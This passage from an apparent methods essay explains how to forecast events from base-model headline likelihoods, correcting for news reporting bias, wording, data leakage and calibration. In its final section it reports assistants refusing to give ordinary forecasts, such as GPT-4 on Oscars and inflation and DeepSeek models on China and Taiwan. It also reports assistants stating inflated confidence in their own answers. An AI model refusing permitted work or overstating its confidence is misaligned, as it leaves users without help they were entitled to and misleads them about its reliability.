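Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared news coverage with deaths for 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023, using articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was over 18,000. Cancer's share of coverage was about 6.5 times smaller than its share of deaths, so a homicide death received roughly 280 times as many mentions as a cancer death. Coverage was very similar across the three outlets despite their different politics, so switching the newspaper in the header would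 probably not remove this kind of bias.

News about jobs is a closer parallel to a forecast than news about causes of death, because an article that mentions cancer need not report a death, and nobody would ask a model to choose between cancer and homicide. For *Media Bias in Economic News* (2013), Heinz and Swinnen read every article about companies creating or cutting jobs in Germany in the newspaper *Die Welt* between December 2000 and September 2008. More than ten times as many articles reported cuts as reported new jobs, even though unemployment fell over the period. Per job, cuts received more than 20 times as much coverage. The per-job figure resembles a reporting ratio more closely, because the raw count of articles also depends on how many jobs companies created and cut.

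### Whether better models remove the bias

There is some evidence that language models partly correct for what people choose to write about. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time gave better estimates than raw text counts for things that happen often but go unmentioned. But the models also overestimated how often very rare things happen, even more than their training text overrepresented them.

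Larger models were better at naming the typical colours of objects. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models on 521 objects. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, since readers already know that bananas are yellow. For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in a large collection of books was right 44% of the time, and small models did no better. The largest GPT-3 model, given five worked examples, was right 82% of the time. As the GPT-3 models grew, their agreement with the book counts rose and then levelled off, while their agreement with human judgments kept rising.

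In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues studied models that match images with captions. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in a collection of two billion really describe something as absent. A person who sees a dog and a cat has no reason to write "there are no parrots". On tests of negation, counting, position and the order of events, freely available models scored 54 points below people on average, and neither more data nor larger models closed the gap. People did supply the missing information when their writing instructions asked for it, and training on what they wrote improved the models.

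These findings concern colours and captions, not news, and they measure something different from what a forecaster needs. Liu and colleagues' prompt began "It is known that most", which elicits a claim about the world. They suggest that large models may have learned what "most" implies, since writers who mention an odd colour seldom say that most such objects have it. A newspaper header contains no such cue. A model might encode the fact that 30% of disputes like this one end in strikes and still give strike headlines 68%, because that is the right prediction of newspaper text. Better models will therefore probably give readings closer to 68%, not 30%. That is still useful, because a forecaster can correct for newspapers' habits only if the model reproduces them accurately.

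### Silence, repetition and anticipation

Reporting distorts a forecast in different ways, depending on whether an outcome produces no articles, many articles, or articles before it has happened.

The estimate is most distorted when newspapers rarely report that an event didn't happen. Suppose workers at a port with no current dispute have a 1% chance of walking out next week. A walkout would produce five articles, while only one normal week in a thousand would produce an article saying that nobody walked out. The expected numbers of articles are 0.05 and 0.00099, so the uncorrected estimate is 98% for an event with a 1% chance. To correct it, the forecaster would have to know that the reporting ratio is 5,000 and not, say, 500, and no archive holds enough articles about events that didn't happen to estimate the ratio that precisely.

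The way around this is to use only the outcome that newspapers do report. Rearranging the three-factor formula for a complete pool of headlines gives

event probability = total likelihood of the reports × N / reporting factor

where N is again the expected number of articles of every kind under the dateline. If the model gives reports of a walkout a total likelihood of 1 in 20,000, N is 1,000 and a walkout would produce five articles, the probability is 0.00005 × 1,000 / 5, or 1%. The price is that nothing cancels any more. If the model underrates every specific story after its cutoff by a factor of ten, the estimate will be ten times too low, whereas a ratio between two headlines would not change.

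The fivefold bias in the port-strike example comes from repetition. *No News Is Good News* (Flynn, 2000), a study of whether press attention prolongs strikes, has the best data on it. The study covers all 90 US strikes between 1980 and 1991 that involved at least 10,000 workers. A news database held an average of 102 articles per strike, counted from a month before the start to a month after the end. The standard deviation was 130, and searches for seven of the strikes found nothing. The reporting factor averages over every way a strike could go, so a few enormous strikes can account for much of it.

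The figure of 102 articles per strike would still be wrong for a headline dated 2 July. The average strike lasted 38 days, so Flynn's window was about 98 days long and the database held roughly one article per strike per day. The forecaster needs the number of articles per strike on the date in the header, which will be far above that daily average just after a walkout and far below it a month later.

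In the same data, Flynn also found an average of 10.5 articles about each strike in the week before it began. Such articles mention a strike without reporting that one has started, and disputes that end in a settlement presumably attract them too. In the port example, an average of 1.5 articles under the 2 July dateline report a strike and 0.7 report its absence. Suppose another 0.8 say only that exporters fear disruption. If the forecaster counts those as strike reports, the reading rises from 68% to 77%. This is another reason to leave such articles out and to set the dateline after the deadline.

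But anticipation also helps, because it makes a non-event worth reporting. Gordon and Van Durme note that people mention what did not happen when they had reason to expect it, as in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." Newspapers print "Port workers avert strike" only because they spent the previous week warning of a strike. The reporting factor for no strike is therefore higher in a dispute that has already made the news, and higher still if most people expected a walkout. A ratio of 5 estimated from disputes that got little coverage would be too large for a widely covered one.

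### Events that newspapers report either way

The simplest remedy is to choose questions for which the reporting ratio is already close to 1. Elections, interest-rate decisions and verdicts come fairly close to the faithful, complete reporting that Wagner and Abend require, because reporters know the date in advance and will write about the result whichever way it goes. Resignations, coups and product recalls have no such date, and reporters have nothing to write about on the days when they don't happen.

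German employment news gives some support for this distinction. Heinz and Swinnen's imbalance of more than 20 to 1 was in coverage of company announcements, which have no fixed schedule. Official unemployment figures do come out on a schedule, and Garz found that rises and falls in the German rate led to equal numbers of negative and positive reports. *Reporting Big News, Missing the Big Picture?* (Ciccone and Rusche, 2025) summarises this result and others that conflict with it. In Britain, good news about unemployment produced fewer reports than bad news. A later reanalysis found no bias against good news once it allowed for how large and how lasting each change was.

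Ciccone and Rusche's study shows why a fixed date is not enough. Germany's main share index, the DAX, has a closing value every trading day, and the country's most-watched nightly news has a live report from the stock exchange on almost all of those days. Research assistants watched 1,846 broadcasts from 2017 to 2024, and only 29% of the live reports gave the day's change. The index fell by 10.5 points on average on the days when they gave the change and rose by 10 on the other days. Overall it rose by about 4 points a day, so anyone who followed the DAX only through the programme would have thought it was falling.

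About half of the gap came from a preference for bad news. The other half came from a preference for big changes, because large movements in the index are more often falls than rises. The preference for big changes is likely to appear elsewhere too. A cut in interest rates will produce more articles than a decision to leave them unchanged, and a surprise election result will produce more than an expected one. These differences in coverage are probably modest. If a cut has a 30% chance and produces one and a half times as many articles as no change, the reading is 39%, a much smaller error than in the strike example, where the reading was 68%.

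A forecaster can sometimes replace a question about an unscheduled event, such as a strike, with one about a scheduled event, such as a vote on a pay offer. If union members vote on 28 June, the result will be news on the 29th whether the headline is "Port workers accept pay offer" or "Port workers reject pay offer". The forecaster still has to estimate how often rejection leads to a walkout, since a rejected offer can lead to more talks instead.

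### Routine documents

Changing the type of document can correct for selective reporting better than changing the question. A table of closing prices includes the DAX on every trading day, including the 71% of days on which the live report left it out. Election returns, league tables, central-bank statements and statistical releases also list each result once, newsworthy or not.

The table must include cases in which nothing happens. Flynn took the list of strikes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which recorded every stoppage above a certain size. A model completing that list would have the same problem as with newspapers, only worse, because the list omits settled disputes entirely. A list of expiring contracts works better. The forecaster could supply a header dated July 2027, a few rows for other unions, and then "Port workers, contract expired 30 June, status:", and score "on strike"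 against "settled" and "talks extended". Each outcome takes one cell, so the reporting ratio is 1 by construction. The entries are also standard terms, which reduces the wording problem.

One drawback is that base models are trained on far more news stories than tables of labour contracts, and no published experiment seems to have checked whether knowledge gained from the stories carries over to a table cell. Also, if eight of the ten rows above the scored one are marked "settled", the model will lean towards "settled". Those rows therefore supply a base rate, and the forecaster should copy them from real records. Official documents can also stop earlier in the training text than news does, as the interest-rate committee's texts did in one part of OLMo-2's data.

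Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to vary with the type of publication. *Addressing the Selection Bias in Media Coverage of Strikes* compares the *New York Times* with the *Daily Labor Report*, which sells subscriptions to industry and labour leaders and does not depend on advertising. The paper's premise is that a strike's industry should affect whether the *Times* covers it more than whether the *Report* does. Readers who negotiate contracts for a living also want to know about settlements, so a header from a specialist newspaper should bring the reporting ratio closer to 1, though the model will have seen less of its text.

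### Estimating the reporting ratio from past cases

If neither remedy is available, the forecaster has to estimate the ratio from an archive. For the port strike, the forecaster would list past port disputes, count the articles printed about each on the day after its deadline, average the counts separately for strikes and settlements, and divide one average by the other.

The list of disputes has to come from a source other than newspapers. Suppose the records show 20 strikes, with 100 articles between them, and 40 settlements, with 40 articles. Strikes then average 5 articles each and settlements average 1, a ratio of 5. If 16 of the settlements received no coverage, a forecaster who looked for past disputes in the newspaper archive would find only 24 settlements, which would raise the settlement average to 1.67 and lower the ratio to 3.

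The past disputes should also resemble the present one. In *Information on Strikes and Union Settlements*, Erickson and Mitchell (1996) found that *New York Times* coverage of strikes and peaceful settlements in large bargaining units depended on whether a strike occurred, how long it lasted, how many workers it involved, whether the federal government intervened, whether the industry was important for setting wages elsewhere, and how close it was to New York. A ratio from small ports in distant states would therefore be a poor guide to a national stoppage. The archive should also come from the newspaper named in the header.

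Recent cases are better than old ones for estimating how much coverage strikes and settlements get, because coverage changes over time. Flynn cites research by Schmidt, which found that coverage of American unions became increasingly concentrated on strikes between 1946 and 1985. Archives also grow, so a strike from 1990 may appear to have had more coverage than one from 1980 only because the database had added publications. Flynn corrected for this by dividing each count by a measure of the database's growth in that year. This correction matters for the ratio of strike coverage to settlement coverage if the strikes and settlements come from different years.

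Counting rules also need care. Our World in Data had to correct its figures within days because it had counted drug overdoses both separately and as accidents. Acisu (2025), a methods note with the same title as the article, describes further checks on how much the results depended on such choices. For the port strike, the forecaster should use the same rules to classify published articles as strikes or settlements as for the model's output. Developers commonly remove duplicate documents from training text, so it is also sensible to count a news-agency story once even if thirty newspapers printed it unchanged.

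The number of cases limits the precision of the estimated ratio. Flynn's counts had a standard deviation about 1.3 times their average. If port disputes vary as much, an average over ten strikes or ten settlements has a standard error of about 40%. The range within one standard error of an estimated ratio of 5 would then be 2.8 to 8.8. With 90 cases of each kind, it would be 4.1 to 6.0, but few kinds of event have that many close precedents.

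A regression can make better use of a mixed set of cases. Ciccone and Rusche fitted a model in which the chance of a mention depends on the size and direction of the index's move. On average, a rise 10 points larger increased that chance by 1.1 percentage points, and a fall 10 points larger increased it by 1.5. In broadcasts simulated from the fitted model, the average change on reported days was −10.52 points, compared with −10.51 in the real broadcasts. This match is limited evidence for the model because they fitted it to the same days. For strikes, the forecaster could relate the number of articles to the size of the workforce, the industry and the outcome, then estimate the ratio for a dispute like the present one.

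All of this measures how newspapers report events, but the distortion comes from what the model has learned about their reporting. The two can differ if the model exaggerates rare events, as Shwartz and Choi's results suggest, or if paywalls kept some newspapers out of the training text. The forecaster can estimate the model's own ratio from a neutral context, such as a page that mentions an unnamed port dispute and gives no date. If strikes make up 59% of the outcomes the model reports in that context (odds of 10 to 7), but records show that 22% of such disputes end in strikes (odds of 2 to 7), the model is multiplying the odds of a strike by 5.

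Dividing the reading by a ratio obtained this way is algebraically the same as multiplying the recorded base rate by the lift, so the neutral page must match the recorded cases just as closely. If the archive gives a ratio of 5 and the neutral context gives 12, the forecaster should suspect a problem with the model or the choice of neutral page before trusting either number.

### The last step of the port-strike example

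The complete pool of headlines gave a reading of 68%, or odds of 15 to 7. Dividing by the reporting ratio of 5 gives odds of 3 to 7, which is 30%, the model's true probability of a strike. This works so neatly because the example assumes that the forecaster knows the ratio exactly. Here is what the same reading, and some others, would imply if the ratio were different:

| Reading before the correction | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
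|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| 68% | 42% | 30% | 18% |
| 95% | 86% | 79% | 66% |

The true probability of a strike is 42% if the ratio is 3 and 18% if it is 10. A forecaster who has counted about ten cases of each kind can't rule out either ratio, and would do better to give that range than to report 30% as if it were exact. The conclusion that a strike is less likely than not is more reliable, because it holds for any ratio above about 2.1.

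Even a poor estimate of the ratio is much better than none. On average, a Brier score is worse than the best possible score by the square of the forecast's distance from the true probability. A forecaster who divides the odds by 5 when the ratio is really 3 says 30% instead of 42%, which adds 0.014 to the expected Brier score. If the ratio is really 10, the same forecast adds 0.015. Leaving the reading at 68% would add 0.070 in the first case and 0.255 in the second.

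## Testing the numbers on events after the cutoff

Nobody has checked the corrections for wording and reporting against real outcomes. The direct check is to forecast events with known results that happened after the model's training cutoff. Researchers have often scored real text from after a model's cutoff, but usually to measure how surprising the text was to the model, which doesn't show whether the model favoured the outcome that occurred.

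### The Talkie experiment

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented one such measurement in *Introducing talkie* as an early attempt to understand how a model anticipates the future. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. They calculated its surprisal, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprisal rose after 1930, most sharply in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

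The curve looks like a record of forecasts getting worse, but every description reports something that happened. Nobody scored a text for an outcome that failed to happen, so the curve can't show which outcome Talkie would have favoured. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models with a 1930 cutoff score a pair of headlines about the 1948 US election, which the Democrats won:

| Model | "Democrats win presidential election" | "Republicans win presidential election" | Reading for the Democrats |
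|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 bits | 58 bits | 80% |
| B | 56 bits | 54 bits | 20% |

Model A's good forecast and model B's bad one would add the same point to a surprisal curve, because the curve uses only the headline that came true.

Newspaper editors use hindsight to choose which anniversaries to cover, and they describe them in present-day words. This also complicates the test, because a description of a 1960s event differs from a 1930 newspaper in much more than the news it reports.

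### What makes later text surprising

The study of this effect is older than Talkie. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained a model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained an identical model on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period. This control removes the effect of some months having harder articles than others:

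| Text | Perplexity, control model | Perplexity, out-of-date model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The gap widened with each month after the cutoff. A model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity overall, but its gap widened at the same rate.

Lazaridou and colleagues also found that perplexity rose fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. They identified 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The out-of-date model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words.

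New names can distort a comparison between headlines. The first time one of the new words appeared in an article, its perplexity was 695. When it appeared again with the first appearance still in the model's context, its perplexity was 76. The difference is about 2.2 nats, enough to make one of two equally likely outcomes look only 10% likely because its headline contains the unfamiliar name. If a headline has to name someone who became prominent after the cutoff, the forecaster should therefore put every rival's name in the background text.

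Surprisal on new text also depends on the kind of text. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, measured surprisal per character on newly published text from several sources. It rose over time on BBC news but stayed roughly flat on new Wikipedia articles. This is probably because they cover different subjects. In a sample of about 500 texts from each source, 98% of the Wikipedia texts were about historical matters, while 92% of the BBC texts were about recent events. On scientific abstracts, surprisal fell sharply around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to researchers beginning to write more like chatbots, which would mean the model had not become better at predicting science. The paper tested event forecasting separately, using questions about future events rather than the likelihoods of news text.

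*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* has the most systematic recent design. The paper trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on web text from each year, then scored every model on every year. It subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year, so the remainder measures only the mismatch in time. Predictions got worse with distance from the training period. But the largest yearly changes in the text came in 2017, when the web crawler that supplied it widened its coverage, so a change in how people collect text can look like a change in the world.

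The style of a text can matter as much as its subject. *A Language Model from 1913* used an assistant model to rewrite questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, while that of TypewriterLM rose from 36% to 40%. The same paper repeated the Talkie measurement on 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines and added a modern model for comparison. That model's surprisal stayed comparatively flat across the centuries, so later descriptions are not simply harder for every model. However, each scored text ended with the year of the event, and a model trained only on text from before 1931 would give "1969" a low probability whatever had happened that year.

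*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) tried to separate the causes with a controlled experiment. The model was trained on classical Chinese books dated to before 1840, then scored on a history compiled between 1914 and 1927 that describes events from 1645 to 1911 year by year. Its surprisal, measured relative to a modern model's, was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But a model that had trained on this history also showed a 9% rise, so a rise doesn't prove that the later events were missing from a model's training data.

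Liu then trained three smaller models on different sets of books. Adding later court records and other late books, which increased the training text by only 2.7%, cut the rise from 33% to 16%. The curves of the models with and without this material separated in the 1820s, where the added court records begin. Another model was trained without books from the Qing dynasty (1644–1912). Its surprisal on events after 1840 was 17% higher than that of the model trained up to 1840, although neither was trained on text about those years. Liu concludes that familiarity with Qing official prose lowers surprisal independently of the events.

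Surprisal has helped to predict stock returns. In *New News is Bad News*, Glasserman, Mamaysky and Qin (2023) retrained a small language model every month on Reuters articles and measured its surprisal on the following month's news. When the yearly change in surprisal was one standard deviation higher, the S&P 500 returned about 3% less over the next 12 months. This forecast uses a statistical relationship between unusual news that has already appeared and later returns, and it doesn't estimate the probability of a particular event.

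### Leaked knowledge

A historical model can be tested immediately on decades of events after its cutoff, but later text is hard to keep out of its training data. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but they report that Talkie still picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier seven-billion-parameter version had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. Leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s would lower the surprisal of events in those decades, which may partly explain why the sharpest rise in surprisal comes later.

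Asking a model about the future doesn't expose such leaks. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes output from Talkie predicting that a second world war is not coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Some of Talkie's training text described that war.

Tests of factual recall are more systematic but miss a great deal. *A Language Model from 1913* asked historical models to explain 1,744 events and give the year of each. The chat version of Talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, about nine events, but never gave the right year as well. However, the base version gave a full answer for only 2.9% of the events before its cutoff, which it should have read about, so a low score on later events doesn't show that a model has read nothing about them. The same paper traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to long-running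 periodicals that libraries date by their first issue. One volume of a series begun in 1882 described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918.

Liu found that asking a model to continue a list is a more sensitive check. An earlier version of the Chinese model was also meant to stop at 1840, but its training text contained thousands of later references. None of Liu's surprisal or biographical tests detected this contamination. But when the model was given the reign names of the Qing emperors up to the one ruling in 1840, its most probable continuation was the name of the next reign, which began in 1851. The corrected model ranked that name 203rd. A forecaster could use similar lists, such as prime ministers or Olympic hosts, though the next entry is sometimes easy to guess without leaked text.

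Even a few leaks can make a model look skilled at forecasting. Suppose a model has no forecasting skill and assigns 50% to each of 100 events, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. If its training data included the results of ten of them and it assigns 100% to those outcomes, its score improves to 0.225. For modern models, choosing events after the release date avoids this problem more reliably than any test for leaks.

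### Scoring what happened against what did not

The closest work to the missing experiment comes from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a substantially different result. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), which uses the same test, specifies that both versions follow an identical opening sentence and that perplexity is averaged over the tokens.

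The models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Base models did better than their chat versions. Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences that differed. Replacing some of the background with sentences from other abstracts in the same field also lowered it. The models evidently used the description of the study to judge its result, which supports supplying background above a headline.

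Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. Accuracy was no higher on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in draft. They also fitted logistic curves relating the perplexity gap to whether the model was right. Every model was right more often when the gap was larger, that is, when it was more confident. They call this calibration, but it is a weaker property than the calibration defined earlier.

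BrainBench also avoids the reporting problem that news forecasts face. The model has to pick the abstract that the journal printed, so it scores better if it has learned that journals prefer dramatic results. A forecaster who relied on a similar preference in the news would overestimate how likely strikes are. The real and altered abstracts also have different writers, and a model may pick up traces of the editing. Luo and colleagues got similar results when GPT-4 wrote the altered versions, but those could contain traces of editing too.

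Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, made a similar comparison using historical events. They trained a model on classical Chinese and scored 92 descriptions of real events and 92 of invented ones. Average perplexity was 31 for real events and 75 for invented ones. Full descriptions of the real events rarely appeared in the training text, so the model had not simply memorised them. Among English GPT-2 models, the gap grew with model size, from a factor of 1.7 in the smallest to 2.5 in the largest. Two small Japanese models showed no reliable difference.

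These results make it plausible that likelihoods carry information about which of two stories is true. But the real events all happened within the period the training text covers, and the groups of descriptions didn't match word for word. The searches found no study that combined future datelines, matched headlines and resolved events.

### A test that would settle it

The forecaster should start with a list of questions written before anyone knew the answers. Forecasting sites and schedules of expiring contracts provide such lists. Drawing the questions from news archives would bias the sample, just as using archives would bias an estimate of the reporting ratio.

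The same person should write the headlines for every outcome, without knowing which one happened. If the true headline came from a newspaper and the false one was invented, a model could pick the true one by recognising human journalism or a sentence it had read. *Test of Time* (2025) shows how much a test's wording can matter. Models' accuracy fell after their cutoffs when the questions were passages from scientific papers with words blanked out, but not when a language model had written the questions from the same papers. Blanked-out passages are therefore useful for finding leaks, but freshly written headlines are better for testing forecasts.

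The forecaster then finalises the dateline, sentence frames and corrections before looking at any scores. Each question gets a probability, and the Brier score summarises how accurate the probabilities are. For more detail, the forecaster draws a calibration curve by sorting the forecasts into groups, such as 60% to 70%, and plotting the average forecast in each group against the share of events that happened. If the forecasts in a group average 65% but only 40% of the events happen, the forecasts in that range are too high.

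The scores mean little without something to compare them with. These baselines use the same questions:

| Baseline | How to calculate it | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Give every question the past frequency for its type | The likelihoods add nothing to the records |
| Undated text | Score the same headlines without a date | The dateline adds nothing |
| Wrong date | Score them under the same day and month of another year | The model is not using the year |

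The dated baselines matter because a model can ignore a date without any obvious sign. Before their correction, Duderstadt and Helm got the answer "Obama" for all 30 years. It was right for eight of them, so a test set from only those eight years would have made the model look accurate. For the wrong-date test, the forecaster also has to change any dates in the background text, or they will conflict with the new one.

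A useful test needs hundreds of events. If the difference between two methods' scores on a single question typically varies by about 0.25, detecting an average difference of 0.02 takes around 600 questions. Splitting 200 questions into ten groups leaves about 20 events for each point on the calibration curve, so an observed frequency of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Related events provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because one national pay agreement can settle a dozen port disputes at once.

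Models with fixed cutoffs could supply more events. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small base models with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Asking each model fifty questions about events in the year after its cutoff would give 600 questions and keep the gap between cutoff and event the same for every model. These models are about the size of the smallest GPT-2, though, so a poor result would be weak evidence about a large modern base model, while a good result would be more informative.

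### Consistency checks

A forecaster can find some errors before the outcome is known, because probabilities have to obey certain rules. The shares in an outcome set are scaled to add up to 100%, so to check the total the forecaster has to ask about each outcome separately. For the port dispute, suppose a strike gets 42% against "no strike", a settlement gets 50% against "no settlement", and extended talks get 35% against "no extension". Only one of these can happen, but the readings add up to 127%, so at least one pair of headlines contains a bias.

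Paraphrases of the same question should also agree. In the earlier example, three sentence frames put the probability of a strike at 25%, 42% and 70%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), are a better scale for measuring this spread because wording errors multiply the odds. The three log-odds are −1.10, −0.32 and 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 1. A single frame is therefore typically wrong by a factor of nearly three in the odds, and the forecaster should give little weight to smaller differences between questions.

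A later deadline should never lower the estimated chance of an event. If the chance of a strike by the end of July is 30%, the chance by the end of August can't be 24%. To test this, the forecaster needs a text that stays true after the event, such as a table entry reading "Strike since 30 June: yes". A headline announcing the strike wouldn't work, because its likelihood should fall once the strike is old news. Small drops in the estimate as the deadline moves later may reflect wording, but frequent large drops suggest that the model is responding to how the date is written and not to the time available.

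Passing these consistency checks doesn't make a forecast accurate. A method that gives every yes-or-no question a 50% chance gives the same answer to every paraphrase and never lowers the chance when the deadline is moved later, but its Brier score is still 0.25.

### Recalibration

If the forecaster has enough resolved events, they can use them to correct the readings. For each event, let *x* be the log-likelihood of the headline for the event minus that of the headline against it, in nats. Logistic regression finds the numbers *a* and *b* that best fit past outcomes in the formula

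log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × *x*

Under the three-factor formula, if the reporting and wording ratios were the same for every question, *x* would equal the true log-odds plus a constant. The best fit would then have *b* = 1, and *a* would subtract the constant. In practice the ratios vary from question to question, which makes *x* noisy, so the fitted *b* is usually below 1. The regression makes these corrections without a count of articles in any archive.

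Here is an invented set of 120 past port disputes, sorted by *x*:

| *x* | Uncorrected reading | Disputes | Strikes | Share that ended in strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The fitted values are *a* = −1.10 and *b* = 0.55, which reproduce the last column exactly. The negative *a* corrects for the model assigning too much likelihood to strike headlines on average. The value of *b* means the log-likelihood differences are nearly twice as large as the evidence justifies.

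The fair test is on different disputes, preferably later ones. Suppose the next 60 disputes have 20 in each row, of which 3, 4 and 11 end in strikes. These are the Brier scores on the new disputes:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected readings | 0.245 |
| Base rate from the first set (28%) | 0.210 |
| Recalibrated readings | 0.181 |

The uncorrected readings do worse than the base rate, but the recalibrated readings do better than it. So a bad Brier score before recalibration is not enough reason to abandon the method.

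But recalibration can't add information. When *b* is positive, the forecasts rank the disputes in the same order as *x* does. If *x* were unrelated to strikes, the fit would give *b* close to zero and every forecast would be close to the base rate, so the forecaster should check whether *b* is clearly above zero. In the example its standard error is about 0.15, which leaves little doubt. With 30 disputes instead of 120, the standard error would be about 0.29, and the same slope could plausibly be due to chance.

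The curve also cannot correct an error specific to a single question. In the port-strike example, *x* was −0.34, and the curve turns the 42% reading into 22%, although the model's true probability is 30%. The correction is too large because the curve subtracts the average bias of past disputes, and in this dispute an unusually rare strike headline had already cancelled much of the reporting bias. Averaging *x* over several sentence frames before fitting would reduce this kind of error.

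The curve also applies only to the kind of event it was fitted to. For example, newspapers will cover an election between evenly matched parties equally whoever wins, so the headlines should give *x* = 0 and a probability of 50%, which is correct. The curve fitted to port disputes would change that to 25%. Fitting one regression to strikes, elections and court cases together would produce a compromise that suits none of them.

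Time causes a similar problem. A curve fitted to events three months after the cutoff will probably be too steep for events two years after it, because the model's information is older and its likelihoods are less informative about the outcome. Recent events should also be a better guide than old ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks and predicted each year's score from earlier years. Using only the latest earlier year cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all the earlier years. Those were ordinary tasks, such as classifying patents, but the same caution applies to a calibration curve. The slope would also be too steep if the model had read about some of the events used to fit the curve, and the forecaster would then be overconfident about events the model had not read about.

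## Comparing the method with asking the model for a probability

Recalibrating probabilities estimated from headline likelihoods takes a hundred or more resolved events. A quicker option is to ask an assistant for a percentage, which researchers call verbal elicitation. Using likelihoods is worth the extra work only if it avoids errors in the assistant's answer or captures information the answer leaves out.

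### Faults in stated probabilities

An assistant may refuse to forecast. When Pham and Cunningham asked GPT-4 in 2023 who would win the Best Actor Oscar, almost half of its 100 replies made no prediction and another 26 named several people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both declined to predict inflation. Pham and Cunningham suspected that OpenAI had discouraged forecasts because its terms of use restrict gambling and financial advice. In Lu's larger trial, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave no answer to nine of 334 questions, all nine about China and Taiwan. A base model cannot refuse, because it always returns a likelihood. But if developers filtered a subject out of the training text, the likelihoods on that subject will be poor, and the forecaster will get no warning.

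The evidence on hedging towards 50% is mixed. In one early comparison GPT-4 had an average Brier score of 0.20, against 0.07 for human forecasters, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *are language models good at making predictions* pointed out that its ratings bunched around 60%. In Lu's calibration plots, models that gave a direct answer tended to be overconfident instead, especially about events they rated as likely. Qwen3-32B was nearly certain of events that happened half the time. Lu saw strong hedging from the two Claude models only when they wrote stories, where they gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

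Consistent hedging is also easy to undo. If a model gives a 60% probability to events that happen 80% of the time, its log-odds are 0.41 when they should be 1.39, and a recalibration curve that multiplies log-odds by 3.4 corrects them.

Base models have a clearer advantage in being less sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reworded questions for the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and measured how much of the variation in the answers came from the rewording. The share was consistently larger for the chat version. Combining answers to several rewordings did little for the base version's calibration, which was already good on each wording separately. These results are for question answering, though, and forecasts based on headlines also depend on wording. No published experiment compares how much rewording a question changes an assistant's stated probability with how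 much rewording a headline changes a likelihood-based estimate.

Later training can also tailor a model's answer to its reader. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how training on human ratings can shift a model's confidence towards what the user already believes. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model, which stands in for human raters during training. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Training against scores like these teaches a model not to express doubt.

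Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found a related effect in ordinary conversation in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed six assistants a question with a proposed answer, either as the assistant's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The stated percentage was 18 points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as the assistant's own reply. A forecaster who asks a model for a prediction and then for its confidence in that prediction will get the inflated figure, but can avoid this by pasting the prediction into a new message as if it were the forecaster's own.

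Using a base model's likelihoods avoids an assistant's tendency to agree with the user. However, the likelihoods also depend on which events newspapers report, and newspapers choose stories to interest their readers. This reporting factor may distort the estimate more than the assistant's agreeableness would.

### Calibration before and after later training

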